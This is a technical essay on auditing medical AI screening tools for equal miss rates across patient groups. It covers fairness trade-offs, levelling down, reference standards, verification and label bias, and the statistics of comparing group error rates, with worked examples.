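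In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that three conditions can all hold only if the disease is equally prevalent in both groups or the software predicts perfectly. The conditions are calibration in each group, the same average score for sick people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people in both groups. The last two correspond to equal miss rates and equal false positive rates, but they apply to the scores themselves, without a threshold.

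A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of the sick and y the average score of the healthy. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its prevalence, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to

y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so prevalence must also be the same. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, where every sick person scores 1 and every healthy person scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if all three conditions nearly hold, then either prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much.

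Both results allow equal miss rates and rule out only certain combinations of fairness measures. A vendor or auditor therefore cannot keep a promise that a system will be "fair on every measure" when disease prevalence differs between groups.

### Gaps that come from the mix of disease

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to comparing error rates at all. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one cut-off to everyone, set where the expected benefit of acting equals the expected burden. If the benefit of finding a case is 50 times the burden of a follow-up, the programme should call back everyone whose risk is at least 2%. People with equal risk are then treated the same, but miss rates will usually differ between groups.

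An invented example shows how. The software sorts people into two risk levels, and its estimates are correct in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 5% risk, called back | 1,000 | 500 |
| Sick among them, found | 50 | 25 |
| People with a 0.2% risk, not called back | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Sick among them, missed | 18 | 19 |
| **Miss rate** | **26%** | **43%** |

Group B did not face a stricter cut-off than group A. Lowering group B's miss rate to 26% would require calling back about 3,700 of its low-risk members to find about seven more cases. That is about 500 follow-ups per case, ten times what the programme considers worthwhile, and members of group A with the same risk would still be turned away. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Unequal treatment shows up among people close to the cut-off, but an error rate also includes people far from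 it.

The argument is sound if the risk estimates are equally good for both groups. But a risk estimate depends on what the software can extract from the image. If the software reads group B's images badly, it will assign low risk to sick members of group B whom a better reader would have spotted. The estimates can still be calibrated, and the table would look the same. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn that calibrated scores can hide discrimination. Their example is a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history.

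The numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Hardt, Price and Srebro construct two situations in which the scores, outcomes and group labels are statistically identical but the causes differ, and one situation seems much less fair than the other. They therefore treat a gap as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of unfairness.

An auditor can investigate a gap in miss rates by comparing similar cases. Suppose the software misses 35% of small tumours and 5% of large ones in both groups. Small tumours make up 30% of the cancers in group A and 60% of those in group B. The overall miss rates are therefore 14% and 23%, even though patients with tumours of the same size face the same risk of a missed cancer in either group. If the auditor reweights group B's cancers to match group A's mix of sizes, group B's miss rate falls to 14% and the gap disappears.

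*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends this kind of weighted comparison, along with an explicit statement of the auditor's causal assumptions. It warns that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real disparities between groups, even if the data are representative. If the way people were selected into the data is skewed, both the raw and the adjusted comparison can mislead.

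The choice of which variables to adjust for can greatly change what an audit finds. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, give a case where adjustment helps. If a model does badly in elderly patients and more of the women are elderly, it will appear to fail women when the real problem is age. But they note that some groups may be examined with different equipment. Adjusting for image quality would then remove part of the disadvantage the audit was meant to find. Grazioso and colleagues make the same point about any variable that stands in for group membership.

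A gap in miss rates has consequences even when the mix of disease fully explains it. In the tumour example, the programme leaves 23% of group B's cancers undiagnosed, and small tumours are the ones screening is meant to find. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues hold that equal miss rates remain desirable when prevalence differs, because the group with the higher miss rate is still at a disadvantage. But the reason for the gap affects the remedy. Retraining the software on more of group B's images may do little if small tumours are hard to see in any patient, while a different scan or a shorter interval between screens might help. An audit should therefore report both the overall gap and the gap between similar cases.

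### Levelling down

Suppose a system misses 10% of sick people in group A and 20% in group B, and each group has 100 sick people. Raising group A's miss rate to 20% would make the rates equal, but it would increase the total number of missed cases from 30 to 40 without helping anyone in group B.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. They illustrate it with an imaginary lung cancer system that misses cancer more often in Black patients than in white patients. The developers first reclassify some borderline Black patients from low risk to high risk. This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms, and they continue until there are too many false alarms to accept. They can still close the remaining gap by reclassifying some white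 patients from high risk to low risk, which delays those patients' diagnoses without helping anyone else.

Developers can make one group worse off without intending to. Many fairness methods search for the most accurate model among those with equal rates, and changing predictions for borderline cases reduces accuracy the least. These methods therefore tend to flag more borderline cases in one group and fewer in the other, which increases missed diagnoses in the second group. Reports usually hide this harm by giving only the difference between the groups' rates. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

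Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified. Taking a scarce good from an advantaged group may be the only way to give others a share, and a developer might withhold a model that works well for one group to pressure a company into fixing it for the rest. They think the scarcity argument fails for cancer detection, since finding one patient's cancer doesn't use up another patient's diagnosis. This is true of the software, but where a clinic has too few follow-up appointments, a loss to one group may allow a real gain for another.

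Some diseases are also inherently harder to detect in one group. Petersen and colleagues give the example of breast tissue, which obscures part of a chest X-ray. If no model can do as well in women as in men, the only way to achieve equal overall accuracy is to make the model worse for men, which is called levelling down. Miss-rate parity is less likely to require this, because a programme can usually lower a group's miss rate by accepting more false alarms in that group. Equalized odds does not allow that, so levelling down is a stronger objection to it than to miss-rate parity.

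The risk of levelling down is still a good reason not to use parity alone. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead, such as a sensitivity of at least 85% in every group. A minimum protects everyone from a very poor test but permits large gaps between groups that meet it. A system with sensitivities of 86% and 99% would pass, although a sick person in the first group is 14 times as likely to go undiagnosed as one in the second. The minimum therefore works well in combination with a limit on the gap and a rule against closing the gap by raising any group's miss rate.

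### Misses that cost different amounts

Equal miss rates can still leave one group with a larger expected loss, as the previous section showed. If the loss from a miss is 1.5 times as large for a patient in group B as for one in group A, and the software misses 20% of group A's cases, then sick people in the two groups face the same expected loss only if it misses 13.3% of group B's cases.

Defining the disease more specifically can make the harm from each miss more similar. An audit of diabetic retinopathy software can count only disease that needs referral, and an audit of mammography can report aggressive cancers separately. Someone still has to estimate any remaining difference in harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such differences can justify different cut-offs for different groups, but the evidence on breast cancer was too weak to estimate the average harm of a miss, let alone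 the harm in each group.

Equal miss rates are a reasonable default when nobody can defend a specific ratio for how much more a missed diagnosis harms one group than another. When there is good evidence that misses do more harm in one group, the concern for sick patients that supports equal miss rates also supports a lower miss rate for that group. A programme that sets a lower rate for this reason should publish the ratio it used.

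### Choosing a standard before seeing the results

Because no system can meet every standard when prevalence differs, someone who picks the standard after seeing the results has a good chance of finding one that the system passes, or one that it fails. The law often doesn't settle the choice. As Grazioso and colleagues point out, the European Union's AI Act requires checks for bias in high-risk systems without specifying how to measure it. An auditor can guard against a convenient choice by writing the standard down first:

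1. **Describe what follows each result.** State what happens to a patient after a positive call and after a negative one, how risky the follow-up is, whether there are enough appointments, and whether anyone else reads the images that the software clears.
2. **Define the disease and the groups.** Give the lowest severity that counts as a case, and list the groups and combinations of groups to compare.
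3. **Choose the main measure and give the reason.** Use the miss rate if follow-up is cheap, safe and available. If follow-up is dangerous, set a limit on the false positive rate as well. If appointments are scarce, also compare the total number of cases each option would find.
4. **Set the numbers.** Fix the largest acceptable gap and the lowest acceptable sensitivity in any group, and rule out closing the gap by raising a group's miss rate.
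5. **Name the adjustments.** List the factors, such as age or tumour size, that will define similar cases, and explain why each is a legitimate basis for comparison. Decide what the programme will do if the overall gap is too large but the adjusted gap is not.
6. **Date and file the record.** Do this before anyone calculates results by group, and log any later change with its reason.

For a breast screening programme, the core of such a record might read: "The main measure is the miss rate for invasive cancer, by ethnicity and age band. Sensitivity must be at least 80% in every group, and miss rates may differ by no more than 5 percentage points between groups. The false positive rate must be no higher than 8% in any group. The programme also reports gaps by tumour size. If size explains a gap, the programme reviews its imaging and screening interval for that group." These figures are illustrative,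 and a real programme would have to justify its own.

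## Establishing who had the disease

An auditor can count a missed case only if someone later finds the disease. A sick person who gets a negative result and never has another test usually goes into the records as healthy. Every miss rate therefore depends on the reference standard, the evidence researchers use to decide who had the disease.

### What each reference standard leaves out

The cheapest reference standard is reader consensus, in which one or more specialists read the same images as the software and their verdict is treated as the truth. If the disease doesn't show on the image, or the specialists overlook it, the software's failure to detect it isn't counted as a miss. Adding more readers corrects individual mistakes, but it can't reveal disease that the image doesn't show. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews 44 studies of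 software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference was a reading of the same image or the researchers didn't state it. The review also cites an experiment on jaws from human cadavers, in which microscopic examination of the tissue established which roots were diseased. Dentists' sensitivity was 16% with a single X-ray film and 89% with a three-dimensional scan. Software that agreed with the dentists about every film would have a recorded miss rate of zero and a true miss rate of 84%. Other experiments put the sensitivity of plain films at 55% and 77%, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

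Labels can also come from radiologists' reports, which many chest X-ray datasets convert into diagnoses automatically. A disease that the radiologist didn't mention is labeled as absent, and the conversion adds other errors.

Biopsy gives much firmer evidence, but doctors take tissue only from patients they suspect have the disease. According to *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, studies of thyroid nodules generally had tissue results only for nodules that surgeons removed, and excluded those that doctors chose to monitor. A cancer in a monitored nodule therefore isn't counted as a case or as a missed diagnosis.

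Registry linkage means matching everyone screened against a regional or national list of cancer diagnoses. It picks up cancers that another hospital diagnosed, but not those that nobody has diagnosed yet or that came to light after the patient moved away. Many studies skip this step. Sossavi and colleagues call verification the main weakness of the 13 breast screening studies they reviewed, because only seven linked negative screens to a registry and the other six counted only cancers found at screening. (Elsewhere they credit 11 of the 13 with including interval cancers, which is hard to reconcile with that count.)

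With fixed follow-up, researchers wait for a set period and count every case diagnosed within it. The length of the wait can greatly change the measured sensitivity. In a British study by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, AI sensitivity was 0.913 for screen-detected cancers alone and 0.541 with 39 months of follow-up. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* counted a high-scoring mammogram as cancer-free only after two more negative screening rounds, which took up to six years.

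A strict rule like this excludes people who don't come back for follow-up. Kelly and colleagues excluded women without a later screen and acknowledge that this may have removed some underserved women, who are the most important to include in an audit of equal miss rates.

### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when a person's test result affects whether, or how, anyone checks it. Screening programmes do this by design, since they investigate only the positives. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* distinguishes two forms. In partial verification, only some patients get the definitive test. If those are the patients with positive results, sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low. In differential verification, some patients get a different reference test. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, for example, 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had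 angiography, the definitive test, and the researchers relied on later follow-up for the other 74. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that differential verification can bias the results in either direction.

Partial verification can make a screening program's miss rate look much lower than it is, as scoliosis screening in Shanghai schools shows. *Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,026 students screened with a combination of manual examination and an AI-assisted 3D scan of the back. The researchers X-rayed all 185 students who tested positive and confirmed scoliosis in 160. They also X-rayed a random sample of 300 of the 4,841 who tested negative and found two more cases. The screening caught 160 of the 162 confirmed cases, a miss rate of 1.2%. But only about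 one in 16 of the students who tested negative had an X-ray, so the two missed cases represent about 32 in the whole group, and the miss rate is about 16.8%.

That estimate is based on two children. A 95% confidence interval for 2 cases in 300 is roughly 0.08% to 2.4%, which would put the miss rate between 2% and 42%. The estimate also describes the whole screening procedure rather than the AI alone.

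For a comparison between groups, the danger is that follow-up finds a larger share of the misses in one group than in the other. In this invented example, each group has 100 sick people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the system | 80 | 60 |
| Missed | 20 | 40 |
| **True miss rate** | **20%** | **40%** |
| Misses confirmed by later follow-up | 15 | 10 |
| Sick people on record | 95 | 70 |
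| **Observed miss rate** | **15.8%** | **14.3%** |

The system misses 20 sick people in group A and 40 in group B. Follow-up confirmed 15 of the misses in group A and 10 in group B. The other 35 people are recorded as healthy, so they are left out of both the number of misses and the number of sick people. As a result, the data don't show the gap, and group B even appears to have a slightly lower false negative rate.

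The distortion follows a simple rule:

true ratio of missed to found = observed ratio of missed to found / share of misses that follow-up confirms

For group B, the observed ratio is 10 to 60. Dividing the 10 by 0.25 gives the true ratio, 40 to 60. Uneven follow-up can also create an apparent gap where none exists. If the system missed 20% of each group and follow-up worked as in the table, the observed miss rates would be 15.8% in group A and 5.9% in group B, so the test would appear to work better for group B because its follow-up was worse.

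Follow-up is likely to be uneven in practice, because missed cases tend to be found in people who get more medical attention. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports how 18 breast cancers were found after a negative screen. Eight could be felt as lumps, one was found by chance on a chest scan, and nine were found on extra MRI scans that the women were having because they were at high risk. Without those scans, some of the nine would probably have been found only after the study ended. A group with less access to MRI will tend to have fewer recorded misses for the same number of real ones.

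### Label bias

Label bias means that recorded diagnoses are wrong more often in one group than in another. It can affect both the software and the audit, because developers often train the software on the same kind of records that auditors use to check its results.

Unequal testing is one cause of incorrect diagnosis labels. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, use "disparate censorship" for any difference between groups in how often doctors order a test. Undertesting is the narrower case in which doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. Many medical datasets label untested patients as negative, so undertesting leaves more of a group's sick members recorded as healthy. Software trained on those labels can learn to give the undertested group low risk scores. If doctors rely on these scores, they test that group even less,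 and the next dataset records still fewer of its cases.

Undertesting does not always make a model worse for the undertested group. Chang and colleagues simulated patients whose true condition they knew and measured how well the models ranked them. When doctors undertested the lower-risk group, the gap in AUROC between groups was at most 0.01. The gap grew when doctors undertested the higher-risk group, which contained most of the cases. It could also grow when the signs of disease differed between groups. When the groups had identical characteristics and risk, undertesting caused no gap. AUROC measures ranking, so these results don't show the size of any gap in miss rates at a threshold.

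There is evidence of unequal testing, though it is less one-sided than the theory might suggest. In records from a Boston hospital, Chang and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely than white patients to get several common tests, including chest X-rays and blood cultures. Because part of the difference could reflect different medical needs, in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) matched emergency patients at that hospital and one in Michigan by age, sex, main complaint and urgency. In Boston, matching shrank the gap in blood count testing from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients still got slightly more blood cultures (10.3% against 9.5%), but Black patients got more troponin tests, which detect heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%). The researchers could not measure how these differences affect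 AI, because they didn't know which patients were actually sick.

Clinicians can also fail to diagnose patients they do examine. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) describes how clinical judgement and access to care shape recorded diagnoses. Petersen and colleagues give the example of coronary microvascular dysfunction, a disease of the heart's small vessels that doctors underdiagnose and that researchers believe mainly affects women. Software that repeats the doctors' mistakes is scored as correct. Suppose doctors diagnose 90 of 100 sick men and 60 of 100 sick women, and the software flags 90% of the diagnosed patients of each sex and none of the others. Its recorded miss rate is 10% for both sexes, but its true miss rate is 19% for men and 46% for women.

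Software that extracts labels from radiology reports is a third cause. When two radiologists checked the automatic labels on 1,000 reports for *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, the software had picked up 97.7% of mentions of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) but only 66.7% of mentions of pneumonia. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues recommend auditing such labels carefully, because checks on labelling software had covered its overall quality but not its performance in different groups of patients.

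Errors in the other direction, where healthy people are recorded as sick, can make software look worse than it is. In the programme of 10,000 people from the first section, 100 are sick and the software misses 20% of them. If 0.5% of the healthy people are wrongly recorded as sick, that adds about 50 false cases. The software correctly clears about 47 of these, but the audit counts them as misses, so the observed miss rate rises to about 45%. Petersen and colleagues cite a study of standard chest X-ray datasets that found label errors were most common in the oldest patients, so a gap in miss rates between age groups in such data may come partly from the labels.

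### Why the records alone cannot settle the matter

A group's recorded rate of disease is its true rate multiplied by the share of cases that doctors diagnose, as long as false diagnoses are rare. If 0.6% of a group has a diagnosis, the true rate could be 0.6% with every case diagnosed or 1% with four in ten cases missed, and the records would look the same. Petersen and colleagues conclude that label bias is "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", and that a model can have equal results across groups on a test set but perform very unequally. Detecting the bias requires new evidence or an assumption about how the errors arose.

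Automated methods make such assumptions too. *KAISEN* includes a procedure for deciding whether a gap comes from noisy labels or from the model, and in simulations it classified 144 of 144 cases correctly. Only one cause was active at a time in those simulations, and the procedure had the correct list of variables that stand in for group membership. When deliberately given the wrong variables, it found no sign of a fault in the model and gave no warning that anything was wrong.

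Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argue that reviewers should check whether every group has an adequate label before applying any measure of parity. An audit that skips this check may end up comparing how well two groups were diagnosed in the past.

### Partial remedies

**Re-reading a sample.** Specialists can re-examine a random sample of images or records from each group and correct the labels, but this is slow. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) reports that labelling one hospital discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes and often involves several clinicians. It develops a way to combine a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one. Re-reading catches errors of interpretation but can't detect a disease that left no trace in the image or record.

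**Testing a random share of the negatives** is the most direct remedy for verification bias, and the Shanghai study used it. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of screening for rheumatic heart disease, gave a confirmatory heart scan to every child who screened positive and to a stratified random sample of the rest, then estimated the missing results statistically. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains a common correction that takes the disease rate among verified people and applies it to unverified people with the same test result.

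Testing a random sample of people with negative results finds few missed cases. In the 10,000-person programme, 20 of the 9,425 people with negative results are sick, so testing 1,000 of them at random would find about two. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* shows by simulation that standard corrections perform poorly when researchers find few false negatives, and an auditor comparing groups needs enough cases in each one. It helps to sample more heavily from people whose scores fall just below the threshold, provided the analysis weights the results to account for this. The definitive test must also be safe enough to give to people who are probably healthy, which usually rules out biopsy.

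**Checking against other health outcomes.** If a group has few recorded misses but many advanced cancers and deaths after negative screens, its misses are probably going unrecorded. A similar comparison exposed a well-known bias in American software that selected patients for extra care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the software gave white patients and sicker Black patients the same risk level, which cut the number of Black patients selected by more than half. Its developers had used the cost of care as a measure of the need for it. Other health outcomes have biases too. Survival, for example, also depends on treatment.

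**Sensitivity analysis.** An auditor can recalculate the miss rate under different assumptions about how many unchecked people had the disease. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, the software found all 25 patients known to need referral, but 15 others with negative AI results had no complete reading by the ophthalmologist. If one of the 15 needed referral, sensitivity was 25 out of 26, or 96.2%. It was 89.3% if three did and 62.5% if all 15 did. The same method works for a gap between groups. In the follow-up example, group B's true miss rate is 18% if follow-up confirmed three quarters of its misses, 25% if it confirmed half and 40% if it confirmed a quarter. The auditor has not shown that the groups have equal miss rates without knowing which of these figures is closest to the truth.

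### Interval cancers that nobody could have seen

Follow-up can also count too much because, as the Norwegian panels found, many interval cancers do not show on the earlier mammogram.

*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 interval cancers from a Norwegian screening trial. Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that images the breast in thin layers. Three radiologists re-examined the screening images, knowing where each cancer was later found, and agreed on a category for each cancer. The researchers then checked whether an AI product had marked the right place.

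| Radiologists' verdict on the screening images | Cancers | Correctly marked by AI |
|---|---|---|
| False negative (obvious signs) | 8 (17%) | 5 |
| Subtle signs that might not have justified recall | 10 (22%) | 5 |
| Non-specific signs that did not justify recall | 9 (20%) | 5 |
| True negative (no signs that justified recall) | 19 (41%) | 1 |

Of the 19 true negatives, 17 were found more than a year after the screen, which fits the idea that many of them grew in the meantime. The exact percentages should be read with some caution, because the sample is small and reviewers can spot a faint sign more easily when they know where to look. Earlier reviews of interval cancers after ordinary mammography classed from 4% to 40% as reader errors, depending on how the review was done.

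A miss rate based on follow-up counts all 46 cancers as misses, although only eight were clear errors. If tumours grow faster in one group, more of its cancers will appear between screens without having been visible at the last one, so its miss rate will be higher even if the software reads everyone's images equally well. Leaving out the true negatives would undercount misses, because these women still had cancers that screening didn't find, and software can sometimes mark a cancer that radiologists judge invisible, as it did once here. A good audit therefore gives two miss rates for each group, one for all cancers and one for those visible on review. The reviewers should not know the patient's group or the software's result.

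### Questions to ask of a reported miss rate

1. **Who decided which people were sick, and from what evidence?** If the evidence was another reading of the same image, the miss rate measures disagreement with the readers.
2. **What happened to the people with negative results?** Find out how many had further tests and whether researchers chose them at random or doctors chose them because they looked ill.
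3. **How long was the follow-up, and which records did it cover?** Ask how many people dropped out in each group.
4. **Did untested people count as healthy?** If so, compare testing rates between groups among patients with similar risk.
5. **Did researchers establish the diagnosis in the same way in every group?** The checklist by Wang and colleagues includes this question and also asks whether data are missing more often for one group.
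6. **How many confirmed misses does each group have?** A rate based on two or three cases can't support a comparison.
7. **How uneven would follow-up have to be to hide or create the gap?** In the follow-up example, the observed rates would be exactly equal if follow-up confirmed 75% of group A's misses and 28% of group B's.
8. **How many of the missed cases were visible at the time?** Ask who reviewed them and what the reviewers already knew.

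## Measuring the gap between groups

Once an auditor knows who was sick, they can calculate each group's miss rate by dividing the number of missed cases by the number of sick people. It is harder to tell whether two groups' rates really differ, because each rate would change somewhat if the programme screened a different sample of similar people. When a group includes only a few dozen sick people, this chance variation is often larger than the gap the auditor is looking for.

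### The calculation, step by step

In the 10,000-person programme from the first section, the software missed 12 of the 80 sick people in group A and 8 of the 20 in group B.

1. **Fix the plan.** The record written before the audit already names the groups and the largest tolerable gap. Add the decision threshold and a list of the comparisons to test. Suppose the plan allows a gap of 5 percentage points and lists four comparisons, one of them A against B. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software toolbox for such audits, warn against choosing comparisons after seeing the results, which makes chance differences look like discoveries. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also recommends a plan that covers subgroups.
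2. **Count the sick people in each group**, and how many of them the software called negative. Each person counts once, however many images they have.
3. **Give each miss rate a confidence interval.** Wilson's method, which the toolbox uses, copes better with small counts than the usual textbook formula. It gives 15% for group A, with a 95% interval of 9% to 24%, and 40% for group B, with an interval of 22% to 61%.
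4. **Test the difference itself.** The two intervals overlap slightly, but that doesn't settle whether the groups differ. The gap is 25 points, with an interval of about 5 to 47. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.025. This means that if the true miss rates were equal, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2.5% of the time.
5. **Correct for the number of comparisons.** An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% cut-off has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the software works equally well for everyone. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With four comparisons, 0.025 becomes 0.10, and the gap is no longer statistically significant.

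The observed gap is five times what the plan allows, but there are too few cases to confirm it. The auditor should report both facts and look for more cases.

Sutariya and Petersen use Holm's version of the correction, which is a little more lenient. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Running fewer tests also makes the correction less strict. With ten groups, comparing every pair takes 45 tests, but comparing each group with everyone outside it takes only ten.

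### How many sick people an audit needs

A miss rate is calculated only from people who have the disease, so including more healthy people doesn't make it more precise. As *KAISEN* points out, the effective sample size for comparing miss rates between groups is the number of sick people in the smaller group.

The standard formula for the number of sick people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

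where p₁ and p₂ are the true miss rates and p is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance cut-off, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. To tell a sensitivity of 85% from one of 80%, put in miss rates of 0.15 and 0.20. The expression in square brackets comes to 1.504. Squaring it and dividing by 0.0025 gives about 905 sick people per group. Dividing that by the prevalence gives the number of people to screen.

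| True miss rates | Sick people per group | People screened per group, at 6 cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% and 35% | 73 | 12,000 |
| 15% and 25% | 250 | 42,000 |
| 15% and 20% | 905 | 151,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes more than three times as many people. Correcting for ten comparisons raises the number needed from 905 to about 1,540. A very large majority group can only partly make up for a shortage of cases in a minority group. Even with unlimited cases in group A, detecting a 5-point gap takes more than 400 sick people in group B.

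Few studies, even large ones, reach these numbers. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 25 of 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. The miss rate doesn't depend on how many healthy people are in the sample, so an auditor can save time by collecting known cases from several years of archives instead of waiting for new ones. For the comparison to be fair, the archived cases must have been found and kept in the same way for every group.

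### The gap between the best and worst groups

Audits with more than two groups often report the highest false negative rate minus the lowest. This number can't be negative, so chance variation pushes it above zero even when the software works equally well for every group.

Suppose four groups each have 100 sick people and a true sensitivity of 80%. Each group's measured sensitivity then varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. On average, the highest of the four measurements exceeds the lowest by 2.06 standard deviations, or about 8 points. This average gap rises to about 12 points with ten groups of 100 sick people, and to about 16 with four groups of 25. For four groups of 100, a gap would have to exceed roughly 14.5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

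*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that this exaggeration affects most of the usual summaries of group differences and is worst when some groups are small. The bootstrap, a common way to get a confidence interval, adds to it. The method repeatedly draws people at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the gap. Each redrawn rate contains the chance variation of the original sample plus that of the new draw. In the example with four equal groups, the average gap grows from 8 points to nearly 12, and the interval almost never includes zero.

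Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part that chance explains. If the four measured sensitivities have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 25. Subtracting the 16 that chance explains leaves 9, so the true standard deviation is about 3 points. A second correction removes the variation that the bootstrap adds. On a standard income-prediction dataset, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant disparities, but the corrected one did not.

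### Resampling patients instead of images

Many datasets hold several images of the same patient. These usually look alike, so software that misses the disease in one tends to miss it in the others. If 100 sick patients have four nearly identical X-rays each, treating the 400 images as independent gives a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for the sensitivity, when it is really about 4. Ordinary chance differences between groups then look statistically significant.

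*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* uses a form of the bootstrap that deals with both repeated images and the upward push on the best-to-worst gap:

1. Draw patients at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test set. Include all of a patient's images each time that patient comes up.
2. Calculate each group's rate in the draw and subtract the group's rate in the full test set. This removes any real difference between groups and leaves only chance variation.
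3. Record the highest remainder minus the lowest.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The average of the recorded values is the gap to expect by chance, and the p-value is roughly the share of them that are at least as large as the observed gap.

To check the method, the researchers shuffled the race labels among patients 100 times, so any gap between groups was due to chance. They then tested models for 13 chest X-ray findings. A sound test with a 5% cut-off should falsely detect a gap in about 5% of cases.

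| Measure | False alarms, counting images | False alarms, resampling patients |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 52% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 21% | 7% |
| AUROC | 13% | 6% |

If there were no racial gap in false positives, an auditor who counted images would therefore still have found a "significant" one about half the time. False positive rates are probably affected most because patients tend to have many more images without a given finding than with it.

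A simpler remedy is to keep only one image per patient, as Sutariya and Petersen did with their chest X-rays, but this discards data. Both remedies require a record of which images belong to which patient. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* lacked this record and treated every image as a separate observation, so its confidence intervals may be too narrow.

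### Comparing within each hospital

Combining data from several hospitals makes the sample larger, but it can create a gap between groups that exists at none of the hospitals. Suppose the software misses 10% of sick people at one hospital and 30% at another, whatever their group. If 80% of group A's sick patients go to the first hospital and 80% of group B's go to the second, the combined miss rates are 14% for group A and 26% for group B.

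In the chest X-ray test set from *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, all 552 Hispanic patients came from one of two hospitals, and most of the Asian patients came from the other. When all patients were combined, 40 of 117 models showed a significant race difference in AUROC, but none did within either hospital. Part of that change may be due to the smaller samples within each hospital, which reduce the test's power.

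It is safest to report each hospital's results separately, along with the average of the within-hospital gaps and the combined gap. In the invented example, the remedy is to find out what is wrong at the second hospital.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

*Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no statistically significant difference in sensitivity by age, race or breast density among 202 patients, and rightly called for larger studies. Other researchers are less careful. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was not significant.

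A test can miss a serious fault, as another check of the resampling method showed. The researchers degraded the scores of one shuffled group by adding random noise as large as the scores' spread, and the test detected a difference in sensitivity only about half the time. *KAISEN* lists three explanations for an audit that finds no gap, all of which produce the same printed result: there is no gap, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small.

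Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the gap is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance. The system passes only if the data rule that out. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) argues that this is the right standard for a regulatory audit because the firm then has to demonstrate compliance. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one in each direction, each with a 5% error rate.

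With a margin of 5 points, the two kinds of test can disagree:

| Sick people per group | Measured miss rates | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Significant difference? | Equal within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% and 20% | −9.3 to 9.3 | No | Not shown |
| 300 | 20% and 30% | 4.2 to 15.8 | Yes | Not shown |
| 1,100 | 20% and 20% | −2.8 to 2.8 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 20% and 21% | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes | Yes |

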